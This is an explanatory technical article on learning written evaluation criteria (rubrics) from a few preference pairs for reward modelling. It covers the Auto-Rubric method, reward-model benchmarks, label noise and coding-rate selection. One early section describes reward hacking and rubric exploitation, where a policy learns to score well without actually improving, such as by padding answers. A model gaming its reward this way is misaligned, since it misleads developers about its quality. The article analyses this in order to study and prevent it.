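# Learning written evaluation criteria from a few preference pairs for reward modelling

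## Reward models, preference pairs and written criteria

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Developers usually make one by gathering a very large number of comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training a neural network to predict the picks. Rubric learning, a newer method, takes a small number of such comparisons, infers written criteria that would explain them, and gives the criteria to a language model that acts as judge. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), from researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group, does this with 70 comparisons. The method works only if criteria inferred from one small set of questions also hold for other questions.

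The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a query (the prompt or task), two responses, and a label that marks the preferred one. For example, the query might be "Suggest a vegetarian dinner for two that I can cook in half an hour." Response A is a plain recipe for chickpea curry. Response B is a longer and more inviting recipe for mushroom risotto that includes chicken stock. An annotator who reads both to the end prefers A because chicken stock isn't vegetarian.

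### Fitting a network to the labels

The usual construction, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe, starts from a copy of the language model. Developers swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number and train the copy on preference pairs. Write r(A) for the number that response A receives. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

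P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the half-trained network scores the curry 2.0 and the risotto 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the annotator prefers the curry. A gap of 0 would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95.

Training makes the labels as probable as possible by adjusting the network's weights to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of each labelled winner. For the dinner pair, that penalty is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the risotto, it would have been 1.31. The push on the gap equals one minus the probability that the network gave to the labelled winner, so the risotto label would have made it about 2.7 times as strong. Labels to which the network gave a low probability therefore change it most.

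The objective constrains only the relative differences between scores and leaves their absolute values free, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Adding 10 to both dinners' scores leaves the probability at 0.73. The curry recipe's score of 2.0 therefore shows only that the network ranks it above the other one, and is no evidence that the recipe is good.

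A trained reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, its scores are the reward, and the model being trained (the policy) shifts towards responses that score well. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates several candidate responses, and the reward model selects the one to show.

### Labels, reasons and reward hacking

One complaint about reward models trained on preference pairs is that they need many labels. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models on two collections, one of 270,000 preference pairs and one of 80,000. Using only part of either collection made the results worse, and combining the two in full made them better. By comparison, 70 pairs is a very small number.

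The other complaint is that nobody can read the reasons for a score. If the network had scored the risotto higher, the number alone would not show whether length, tone or some habit of the annotators was responsible. Wolfe adds in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a single preference label combines every dimension of quality, so a developer who wants to change one of them has no way to do so separately. This affects safety teams most, because their requirements change often and each change can mean collecting preferences again.

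Opacity also makes reward hacking harder to catch. Reward hacking happens when a policy learns to produce responses that score well without being better in the sense that the reward model was supposed to measure. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a published reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and the same wrong answer with a clause of padding at the end scored 4.66. Correcting the error raises the score by 0.01, while adding the padding raises it by 0.19, so training on such scores would encourage wordiness much more than accuracy.

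A policy can still exploit written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as a kind of overfitting, in which the policy learns to satisfy one particular wording of what people want. But a developer can at least read that wording.

### Judges and rubrics

A judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. A pairwise judge sees two responses and names the better one, while a pointwise judge sees one response and grades it, perhaps from 1 to 5. Neither needs special training. Wolfe lists the known weaknesses: judges tend to favour responses that are long, appear in a certain position in the prompt, or were written by the same model as the judge, and they do badly on problems they could not solve themselves. Judges are also sensitive to the details of their instructions, so the instructions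 are worth learning.

A criterion is one written requirement or check, and a rubric is the whole set that goes into the judge's prompt. (Many papers, *Auto-Rubric* among them, also call a single criterion "a rubric", so a count of rubrics in the literature may be a count of sentences.) A query-specific rubric serves one query. A general rubric is fixed and serves every query; the papers often call it "query-agnostic". For the dinner query the two might look like this, with the general criteria paraphrased from the ones that *Auto-Rubric* inferred from human preferences:

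| Query-specific rubric | General rubric |
|---|---|
| The dish contains no meat, no fish and no stock made from either. | The response keeps exactly to the user's explicit constraints. |
| Preparation and cooking together take at most 30 minutes. | Key factual claims are right, and unsupported ones are absent. |
| The quantities suit two people. | The response covers every part of the request. |
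| The steps are in an order that one cook can follow. | The structure is clear and the wording has no filler. |

A judge using the specific rubric in the left-hand column only has to find chicken stock in the ingredient list and reject the risotto. With the general rubric in the right-hand column, it must first work out that "vegetarian" is a constraint and that chicken stock breaks it, a step a weak judge may miss. But the specific rubric is useless for the next query, which may be about a tax form, so a person or a model has to write a new one each time.

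Shan and Shao express the same contrast in terms of probability. A general set of principles is a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), fixed before the query is known. A query-specific rubric is a draw from P(R | x), the distribution given the query x. They offer this as a common notation and note that systems that update their criteria need not carry out real Bayesian inference.

### Searching over sentences instead of weights

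A trained reward model is the result of a search over network weights, usually billions of them. In rubric learning the judge's weights never move, and the search runs over sentences. *Auto-Rubric* writes the goal as

R* = arg max over R of Σ 1[the judge, given R, picks the labelled winner of pair i]

where the sum runs over the preference pairs and 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words: find the rubric with which the fixed judge gets the most pairs right.

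This objective resembles the Bradley-Terry objective but has no gradient to follow. The Bradley-Terry penalty changes smoothly with the weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust them. Changing "no meat" to "no meat or meat stock" in a rubric either flips the verdict on the dinner pair or leaves it alone, and the only way to find out is to run the judge again. There are also far too many possible rubrics to search exhaustively, so *Auto-Rubric* first finds criteria that work for single pairs, then condenses them into a short general rubric.

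The formula counts only pairs already in hand, so it doesn't measure whether a rubric will work on new queries, which is the central dispute in the field. A rubric consisting of "prefer the recipe without chicken stock" gets full marks on the dinner pair but is irrelevant to nearly every other query. *Auto-Rubric* explicitly assumes that the criteria behind human preferences carry over well from one query to another, because people generally like logical, well-organised and factual answers whatever they have asked. That is plausible for broad virtues, but much less obvious for the narrow checks that often decide a close comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that many trained networks also generalise poorly, especially those that output only a score, and become unreliable when the subject or difficulty of the queries shifts.

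Criteria don't have to come from preference pairs. Experts can write them, as physicians did for HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a separate rubric for each conversation. The resulting criteria are trustworthy but take a great deal of expert time to write. A language model can also generate criteria from the query, sometimes with other material. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* work that Wolfe reviews, a model is given the query and a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 weighted criteria. This takes little effort, but without labels there is no direct check that the criteria match what people prefer. Labelled pairs provide that check, because we can test whether a judge using a proposed rubric picks the labelled winner. From here on, "learning a rubric" means using labelled pairs to find the criteria.

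Researchers steered models with written principles before they tried to infer those principles from preferences. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write principles by hand and a language model gives feedback based on them. In 2024 Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used composable written rules as rewards for safety training. The same year Findeis and colleagues introduced Inverse Constitutional AI, which instead compresses a set of preferences into principles. *Auto-Rubric* also infers its criteria from preferences.

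### Four benchmarks and their scoring rules

Most of the evidence about learned rubrics comes from scores on four public test sets. All four provide responses with a known winner, and the basic measure is accuracy. When the responses come in pairs, this is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the labelled winner.

RewardBench holds 2,985 queries, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Random guessing scores 50%. Lambert and colleagues average over the sections, so the 358 chat queries count as much as the 1,431 reasoning queries. They also add a fifth section of older preference data at half weight. The benchmark is now dated. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after training.

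RewardBench 2 has 1,865 queries in six subsets: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the response stays on the question) and ties. In the first five, the judge must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties subset contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines whether every right answer ranks above every wrong one and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

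Malik and colleagues state that the overall RewardBench 2 score is an unweighted average of the six subset scores. Ties has 102 queries and focus has 495, so one ties question moves the overall score almost five times as far as one focus question. Other papers do not always average this way. *Auto-Rubric* reports an overall 82.27% for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, when it uses the paper's rubric. Weighting the paper's subset scores by subset size reproduces that figure almost exactly, whereas equal weights give about 79.4%. Equal weights also lower the model's score without a rubric from 75.55% to about 70.9%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out ties altogether. Overall scores from different papers are therefore not safe to compare without checking how each paper averaged its subset scores.

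Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. The relation was much weaker in reinforcement learning, where the scores could be used to identify poor reward models, but a wide range of decent ones produced policies of about equal quality.

RM-Bench has 1,327 queries covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each query has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which makes nine comparisons per query. Liu and colleagues report "normal" accuracy where the styles match, "easy" accuracy where the right response has the richer style, and "hard" accuracy where the wrong one does. Their overall score averages the domains. One leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6%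 on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance, so the style cues were misleading it.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the smallest of these benchmarks, with 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one objectively correct and one with an error, so style is little help in identifying the correct one. The judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that always chose the first response would score zero.

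## Writing and testing criteria for one preference pair

The search for criteria in *Auto-Rubric* begins with individual preference pairs. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that might explain the label, and a judge uses them to compare the two responses. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model rewrites the criteria. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, calls this a propose-evaluate-revise loop. A later version, retitled *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), calls it "local induction". The loop consists of repeated calls to a language model, which is Qwen3-32B in the paper's experiments.

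### The three prompts

| Call | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The query, both responses and the label | One or more criteria, with a reason for them |
| Evaluate | The criteria, the query and both responses, without the label | A rank for each response, with an explanation |
| Revise | The query, both responses, the label, the failed criteria and feedback on the failure | New criteria, with a reason for them |

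The first prompt tells the model to analyse what is good and bad in each response and to write criteria that rank the two correctly. The number of criteria per pair is adjustable, and defaults to one in OpenJudge, the software that now includes the method.

The judge must give rank 1 to the better response, and its prompt rules out ties: "No two responses can have the same rank value." So the judge picks a winner even when a criterion is irrelevant to both responses.

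A program then compares the ranking with the label. For a query x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loop is:

R₀ = Propose(x, y⁺, y⁻)

pass(Rₜ) = 1 if the judge, given Rₜ, ranks y⁺ above y⁻, and 0 otherwise

Rₜ₊₁ = Revise(Rₜ, x, y⁺, y⁻) if pass(Rₜ) = 0

The loop stops once a set of criteria produces the correct ranking, or after 10 rounds. After a failure, the model is asked why the old criteria did not produce the correct ranking and how the expected and actual rankings differ, and it then writes a new set.

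Xie and colleagues give no rule for discarding criteria from pairs that never pass. Their published algorithm adds whatever the loop returns for each pair to a common pool, from which a later step selects. With human labels, 95.8% of pairs pass by the end of the loop, so about three pairs out of 70 would contribute criteria that failed the test. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues also write criteria by contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one, but they keep only the rubrics that lead to the correct prediction.

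### An invented example

The example below uses the dinner pair, in which the annotator rejected the risotto because of its chicken stock. The model outputs in it are made up.

In the first round, the model writes the criterion "The recipe is vegetarian, quick and practical for two people." The judge treats a mushroom risotto as vegetarian and ranks it first because its instructions are fuller. The labelled preference is the curry, so the criterion fails.

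Suppose the feedback includes the judge's explanation that both dishes are vegetarian. The model rechecks the ingredients and writes: "Check every ingredient, including stocks and sauces, against the diet the user asked for. A forbidden ingredient outweighs any advantage in detail or style." With this criterion, the judge finds the chicken stock and ranks the curry first, and the loop stops.

The first criterion was perfectly true. It failed because the judge did not apply it carefully enough, so the loop is really looking for wording that works on this particular judge. Several other revisions would have passed as well:

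| Revised criterion | Use for other queries |
|---|---|
| Every ingredient, including stock, fits the user's diet. | Helps whenever the user names a diet |
| The shorter and plainer recipe is better. | Misleads when the user wants detail |
| The main ingredient is chickpeas. | Almost none |

The test gives all three the same result, so only the language model's tendency to write sensible criteria favours the sensible one.

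### How often the loop succeeds

Xie and colleagues ran the loop on two sources of preferences. The human labels come from the general-topic part of a collection that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released at NVIDIA. The other source is UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses. The share of pairs on which the judge recovers the label rises as follows:

| Labels | First draft | After two or three rounds | At the end |
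|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 86.1% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 93.9% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

Both curves flatten at about the sixth round, and later rounds add less than one percentage point. Revision fixes the criteria for about 70% of the pairs whose first draft failed on the human labels, and for about 87% on the GPT-4 labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 scores more uniformly than people do, which would make its choices easier to put into words.

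Most of the success comes before any revision, and some of it may not be due to the criteria. The curves start from the first draft and don't show how often the same judge would pick the labelled winner on the same pairs with no criteria. Without that baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the 86.1% is due to the first draft.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, gives more direct evidence. Xie and colleagues built a complete rubric from HelpSteer3 pairs in three ways and gave each rubric to Qwen3-32B as judge. One way, "single pass", keeps the first draft. Another, "revision without checking", rewrites the criteria without testing them against the label.

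| Method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Single pass | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Revision without checking | 81.98% | 85.79% |
| Full loop | 82.27% | 88.11% |

On RewardBench 2, the check makes little difference. The full loop beats unchecked revision by 0.29 points, or about five of 1,865 queries. That gap could easily be chance, because the score had a standard deviation of 0.35 when Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times on different samples of pairs. The improvement on this benchmark seems to come from revising the criteria.

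The results on RM-Bench are the opposite. Unchecked revision scores slightly worse than the first draft and barely better than no rubric, while the full loop scores 2.32 points higher than unchecked revision. The full method's standard deviation over five repeats was 0.22, so this gap is unlikely to be chance if the ablated versions vary no more than that. The ablation doesn't test why this happens, but one possible reason is that the wrong response in RM-Bench often has the more attractive style. A judge's bias toward style may also cause many first drafts to fail, in which case the revisions that pass the check would be the ones that counteract it.

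If 86.1% of first drafts pass, about 60 of 70 pairs need no revision, so the full loop and the single pass should differ only in the criteria from about ten pairs. Yet their final rubrics score about two points apart on both benchmarks. Those ten pairs may matter most, because they are the ones where the judge's habits lead to the wrong verdict. Part of the difference could also arise later, when the method selects and merges criteria, since a small change in the pool might produce a quite different final rubric.

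### What a pass proves

Xie and colleagues write that the loop finds criteria that can "provably explain observed preferences". A pass establishes only that one judge, with these criteria in its prompt, picked the labelled winner of one pair. This is much weaker than showing why the annotator preferred the response.

The model that writes the criteria has seen both responses and knows which one won, so it can describe something found only in the winner. A judge that follows the description will then choose correctly on that pair. For example, one of the two sample criteria in ModelScope's original guide to the software says that the better answer traces a problem with rotating a chessboard pattern to the use of unrotated UV coordinates (the coordinates that place an image on a 3D surface). That may well be the right diagnosis, but it solves one problem and gives a judge almost nothing to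 use on other queries. Xie and colleagues hope that a judge will reason by analogy from such concrete details. Choosing correctly on the chessboard pair can't test this, because the judge can apply the criterion there without any analogy.

Any criteria will also pass if the judge already picks the right response without them. If Qwen3-32B would have detected the chicken stock without criteria, then "The main ingredient is chickpeas", "The answer is polite" and an empty rubric would all pass on the dinner pair. An easy check is to run the judge without criteria first. If it gets the pair wrong without criteria and right with them, that is evidence that the criteria affected its judgment. The printed algorithm doesn't include this check.

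Even then, a single pair provides little information. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, and less when one answer is likely in advance. At a first-draft pass rate of 86.1%, the average is about 0.58 bits. That is far too little to determine the wording of a criterion, which must come almost entirely from the two responses and what the language model had already learned about good answers. This may be why so few pairs are enough, since the labels only have to guide the choice among criteria the model could already write. Because a label carries so little information, it also gives little protection against a plausible criterion that fits the pair by chance.

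One pass is weak evidence that a criterion is useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a useful criterion passes on 95% of the pairs it applies to and a useless one passes on 75%, because the judge is right that often by itself. A pass then multiplies the odds that the criterion is useful by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which raises a 50% probability to 56%. Ten passes on ten separate pairs would raise it to about 91%. A failure is more informative than a pass, since it divides the odds by five, but the loop responds to a failure by writing a new criterion and trying again on the same pair.

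Repeated attempts can let an unhelpful criterion pass by chance. Xie and colleagues run their open models with random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7, so the judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Suppose the judge picks the labelled winner of a hard pair 30% of the time, whatever the criteria are. If each round takes one verdict, the chance of at least one pass in ten rounds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The loop would then credit whichever criterion was in the prompt when the judge happened to pick the winner. Requiring five correct verdicts out of five in the same round cuts the chance of a pass in ten rounds to about 2%. Developers could also swap the order of the responses between runs to catch a judge that chooses only by position.

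A pass is also ambiguous when the model writes several criteria for a pair. The judge receives them together and returns one ranking, so the pass applies to the whole set, and two useless criteria can enter the pool alongside the one that decided the comparison.

The check still has some value, since the RM-Bench result suggests that it removes, or at least repairs, some criteria that would have made the final rubric worse. It filters out wording that the judge can't use. Failing the check is good evidence against using a criterion with this judge, but passing it is only weak evidence that the criterion is right.

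### Mistaken labels

The loop treats every label as correct. If an annotator missed the chicken stock and preferred the risotto, the model would try to explain that label and would probably find a criterion that fits, such as "The better recipe makes the dish sound appealing and explains each step." The judge already favored the risotto, so this criterion would pass in the first round.

It is hard to say how common such labels are in HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues had three to five people independently judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded pairs where those three differed by more than 2, and rounded the average to get the label. After this filtering, they report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 overall and 0.896 for the general-topic part. Kappa is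 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these values are high.

These agreement figures are not error rates. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to filtering out outliers and contested pairs. The weighting also penalises large differences much more than small ones, so scores of −1 and 1 count as close. Yet two annotators who give those scores disagree about which response is better, and the loop uses only that judgement.

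If Wang and colleagues' filter measures disagreement as the difference between the highest and lowest of the three retained scores, then whenever a pair has a winner, all three retained annotators chose it. The only opposite scores that can pass the filter together are −1 and 1, and any mixture of the two rounds to 0, a tie. But two other annotators' scores may have been discarded. Scores of −1, −1, −1, 2 and 3 would give a label of −1, although the two people with the strongest views preferred the other response. Such a label may not be a mistake, but criteria inferred from it present one side of a disagreement as the general view.

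For any given rate of label errors, the final pass rate sets a minimum for how many wrong labels end up with a passing rubric. Only 4.2% of HelpSteer3 pairs end in failure. If 10% of the labels were wrong, at least 5.8% of all pairs would have a wrong label and a passing rubric, even if every failed pair was mislabelled. Revision could make this worse. A competent judge should disagree with wrong labels more often than with right ones, so wrong labels are probably over-represented among the pairs that fail the first draft, and the loop then revises the rubrics for those pairs to make the judge agree with the label.

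The concern is greater for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench as a judge and tends to favour its own responses and those of similar models. UltraFeedback contains different pairs, so GPT-4's error rate there may be higher or lower than 14%. If it were 14%, a final pass rate of 99.2% would mean that at least 13 pairs in every 100 had a wrong label and a rubric that supported it. A higher pass rate on GPT-4's labels therefore doesn't show that they are better, since GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B may share some tendencies.

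### Whether later stages catch the errors

Xie and colleagues rely on two later stages to make up for what the single-pair test can't show. They select a varied subset of the pooled criteria and merge it into five broad headings, and they evaluate on benchmarks whose queries weren't used to write the criteria.

Selection uses the coding rate, which depends only on how the criteria differ as text, without using any label or verdict. It can remove near-duplicates, such as a fifth version of "be accurate", but it can't recognise a false criterion. An eccentric criterion from a mislabelled pair may even have an advantage, because it resembles nothing else in the pool. Merging could help more, since a language model that has to fit about 60 criteria under five headings will probably drop or soften the oddest ones. But merging uses only the criteria and doesn't check them against the pairs.

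The rubrics raised Qwen3-32B's scores on all four benchmarks, which is evidence that they help on new queries. The results varied little when Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different samples of HelpSteer3 pairs. If a few bad labels could ruin a rubric, at least one of the five samples would probably have produced a clearly worse one. The rubric from GPT-4's labels also did nearly as well as the one from human labels, averaging 85.09% over the four benchmarks against 86.26%. Mistakes in single pairs therefore seem to do limited damage to the final rubric.

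That conclusion is about whole rubrics, and it leaves the individual criteria mostly untested. A rubric with four good headings and one bad one can still beat no rubric. Xie and colleagues also tested the five headings of the HelpSteer3 rubric separately on held-out pairs. Used alone, each picked the labelled winner in only 59% to 68% of the cases where it favoured either response. The drop from 95.8% shows that a pass rate on the source pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on other pairs. It doesn't measure how badly the original criteria generalise, because the headings are much broader than the criteria that passed on single pairs. Reading a criterion as a true statement about what people prefer requires testing that criterion on other pairs.

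### Choosing pairs and rounds

OpenJudge recommends using at least 50 to 100 labelled examples that have clear preferences, consistent labels and queries covering the intended use, and it warns against including debatable cases. It suggests collecting more data if there are fewer than 50 examples, or having a model write the rubric from a task description.

Using clear preferences protects against label noise but often makes the tests uninformative. When one response is obviously better, the judge usually picks it without any criteria, so any criterion will pass. The most useful pairs are ones on which people agree strongly and the judge, without criteria, is wrong. HelpSteer3 makes these fairly easy to find because its labels record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. A developer could keep only pairs with a label of at least 2 in either direction, run the judge on them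 without criteria, and start with its errors. A few of these apparent errors will be mislabelled pairs, so a person should read them first, which takes an afternoon for 70 pairs.

Strength scores may not be comparable across sources. Wang and colleagues found that the general, science and code labels, all from one vendor's annotators, clustered around −2 and 2, while the multilingual labels from another vendor clustered around 0. They suggest that annotator training or query difficulty may explain the difference. A single cut-off on strength would remove far more of the multilingual pairs than of the others.

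The annotators' instructions also matter. For code, Wang and colleagues told them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A conventional reward model trained only on those labels got 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and random guessing would get 50%. The labels weren't necessarily wrong, because the annotators were judging more than correctness. Criteria inferred from the same pairs would probably favour well-commented code, so the pairs would be the wrong data for a developer who wants a correctness checker.

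HelpSteer3 annotators also gave a reason for each choice, in 10 to 50 words. The input format in the ModelScope guide has an optional field for such reasons. Showing them to the model that writes the criteria should reduce guessing. A developer could instead withhold the reasons and use them to check the inferred criteria. For example, if the annotator wrote "contains chicken stock" and the model wrote "is shorter", the criterion is wrong even though it passes the test.

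The main reason to limit the number of rounds is that each additional round gives a useless criterion another chance to pass by luck. The number of model calls matters less, since ten full rounds take 20 calls (one proposal, ten evaluations and nine revisions) and most pairs need only two. A limit of about five rounds loses little, because most of the improvement comes in the first two or three and the curves are flat by the sixth. A pair that still fails is worth reading, and its criteria are probably best left out.

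### Testing a criterion on other pairs

The most valuable addition would be to test each criterion on pairs other than the one that produced it, before it enters the pool. Feedback Forensics, a tool for finding which objectives a set of preference labels reflects, offers one way to do this. A judge applies one written objective to every pair in a dataset and can mark it as not relevant to a pair. The tool then reports relevance, the share of pairs to which the objective applies, and accuracy, how often the judge's choice matches the original label on those pairs. "The main ingredient is chickpeas" would have a relevance close to zero, while "The shorter response is better" would apply to nearly every pair, and its accuracy would show whether the annotators preferred shorter responses.

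Adapting this to the loop requires a different judge prompt, because the current one doesn't allow ties, so the judge has to pick a winner even when the criterion is irrelevant. It also requires the judge's verdicts without any criterion, since high accuracy may again come from the judge rather than the criterion. No new labels are needed. With 70 pairs and 60 criteria, each criterion can be tested on the 69 pairs that did not produce it, which takes 4,140 judge calls.

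Testing a criterion on the other 69 pairs would be reasonable if the criterion is broad, but a narrow one applies to too few of them. A criterion that applies to a fifth of all queries would have about 14 relevant pairs, on which an observed accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 12 points. A rule about vegetarian ingredients might apply to one query in a hundred, which leaves about a 50% chance that none of the 69 pairs involve it. A developer would have to collect more labelled pairs about food to be confident in keeping such a rule.

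## Reducing the criteria to a short rubric and deciding when to stop

The loop produces a pool with at least one criterion for each pair. *Auto-Rubric* describes this pool as redundant and fragmented because the model writes the same demand for clarity in many slightly different ways, and many other criteria apply only to the query that produced them. Repetition may also distort the verdicts, since a judge that reads eight versions of "be clear" and one of "be accurate" could lean towards clarity.

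Other collections of criteria have the same problem. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found at least seven criteria for most preference pairs in the OpenRubrics data. When they removed a few criteria at random from the training data and retrained the reward model, its accuracy of 95.65% changed by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that many criteria are redundant. But a reward model that had learned to ignore its rubric would give the same result, so the experiment shows only that this model did not need the removed criteria.

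Xie and colleagues shrink the pool by selecting about 60 varied criteria and then merging them into five themes.

### Measuring variety with the coding rate

The selection works on embeddings. An embedding model converts each criterion into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that criteria with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

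The coding rate combines all these similarities into one score for the whole set. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, used it to train neural networks whose internal features stay varied. *Auto-Rubric* uses this form:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here n is the number of criteria, E is a matrix with one embedding per column, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, EᵀE contains the cosines between criteria. The determinant (det) grows with the volume that the embeddings span, so an embedding that points in almost the same direction as an earlier one increases it only slightly.

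For two criteria with cosine c, the formula with natural logarithms reduces to ½ ln(9 − 4c²), which is largest when c is 0. The table applies the formula to criteria for the dinner query, using invented cosines.

| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| "Every ingredient fits the user's diet" | 0.805 |
| The same, plus "The steps are in a workable order" (cosine 0) | 1.099 |
| The diet criterion, plus "No ingredient breaks the user's diet" (cosine 0.8) | 0.931 |
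| The diet criterion, plus an exact copy of it | 0.805 |
| The diet and steps criteria, plus a copy of one of them | 1.073 |

The last row is lower than the second, so adding a criterion can reduce the rate. This happens because the formula divides by n, which dilutes every criterion already in the set. A criterion with a new meaning more than makes up for the dilution, while a copy doesn't. (In the fourth row the copy changes nothing because there is no other criterion to dilute.)

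Longer vectors also raise the rate, whatever their direction, so Yu and colleagues recommend putting the vectors on a common scale, for example by giving each one length 1.

### Selecting criteria batch by batch

Finding the subset with the highest coding rate is impractical. There are about 397 billion ways to choose 60 criteria from 70, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. *Auto-Rubric* instead uses a greedy search, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most. Choosing 60 from 70 this way takes 2,430 evaluations of the formula. The first choice is arbitrary because any single unit-length embedding gives the same rate, 0.805, but later steps favour criteria unlike those already chosen.

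The search alternates with the loop that writes the criteria:

1. Draw 10 preference pairs and run the loop on each.
2. Add the new criteria to the ones selected so far.
3. Select again from the combined pool and record the change in the coding rate.
4. Stop once the gain has been below 0.002 for two batches in a row.

The HelpSteer3 run had a negative gain in the sixth batch and stopped after the seventh, hence the figure of 70 pairs. ModelScope's guide to the software lists the same defaults and adds upper limits of 50 rounds and 200 criteria.

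A strict maximiser would never record a negative gain, because the objective allows any subset up to a size limit, so the previous selection is always available. The software must therefore be keeping some new criteria even when they lower the rate. If each pair contributes one criterion, the search keeps about 60 of 70, and most of the shortening would then happen in the merging step.

### Selecting without labels

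The coding rate uses no labels because Yu and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work on unlabelled data. Their full method, maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²), can still use labels, because it subtracts the coding rate within each class from that of the whole set. The ModelScope guide calls its selection step MCR², but the formula in *Auto-Rubric* has only the whole-set term.

The search ignores the preference labels, which is a problem when criteria contradict each other. "The shorter response is better" and "The longer response is better" differ by one word, and embedding models usually place such sentences close together. The search would therefore treat them as near-duplicates and tend to keep only one. Small differences in angle would determine which one it kept, even though the labels could show which one matches the preferences.

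Because the coding rate favours unusual criteria, a doubtful one can also end up in the final rubric. One check in the first version of the HelpSteer3 rubric requires the judge to credit "Steamboat Willie", and not "My Old Kentucky Home", as the milestone in early cartoons with synchronised sound. However, "My Old Kentucky Home" had synchronised sound in 1926, two years before the more famous "Steamboat Willie". A judge that followed the check could penalise a correct answer.

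Selecting criteria by labels requires many judge calls and is prone to noise. Building a rubric of 10 criteria from a pool of 70, by adding at each step the criterion that most improves the judge's accuracy on 70 pairs, would take 45,850 judge calls, whereas the coding rate needs only one embedding per criterion. An accuracy of 80% measured on 70 pairs also has a standard error of almost 5 points, so many of the apparent differences between criteria would be due to chance. Some methods use labels despite these problems. Inverse Constitutional AI selects principles by how well they reproduce the labels, and Support Vector Rubrics learns weights for the criteria and prunes some of them.

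With so few pairs, it seems reasonable to use the labels only to remove criteria that clearly do harm, and to use the coding rate to select among the rest.

### Why the curve flattens

Xie and colleagues take the early stop as confirmation that a small part of the dataset captures the core criteria behind people's preferences, but some of the flattening comes from the formula.

If every criterion is completely new, so that all the embeddings are at right angles, the coding rate of n criteria with ε = 0.5 is (n/2) ln(1 + 4/n). This rate can never exceed 2, and it is already 1.92 at 50 criteria and 1.94 at 60, so later batches can add almost nothing to it, even if every criterion in them is new.

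The table gives the gain from each batch of 10 criteria in this case and in another where any two criteria have a cosine similarity of 0.8. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

| Batch | All at right angles | Every cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.682 | 1.073 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0023 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.0015 |
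| 7 | 0.009 | 0.0011 |

Even in the first case, the gain drops below 0.002 in the fifteenth batch, and the rule stops the search after the sixteenth. The rule would therefore stop the search at 160 pairs even if every pair produced a new idea.

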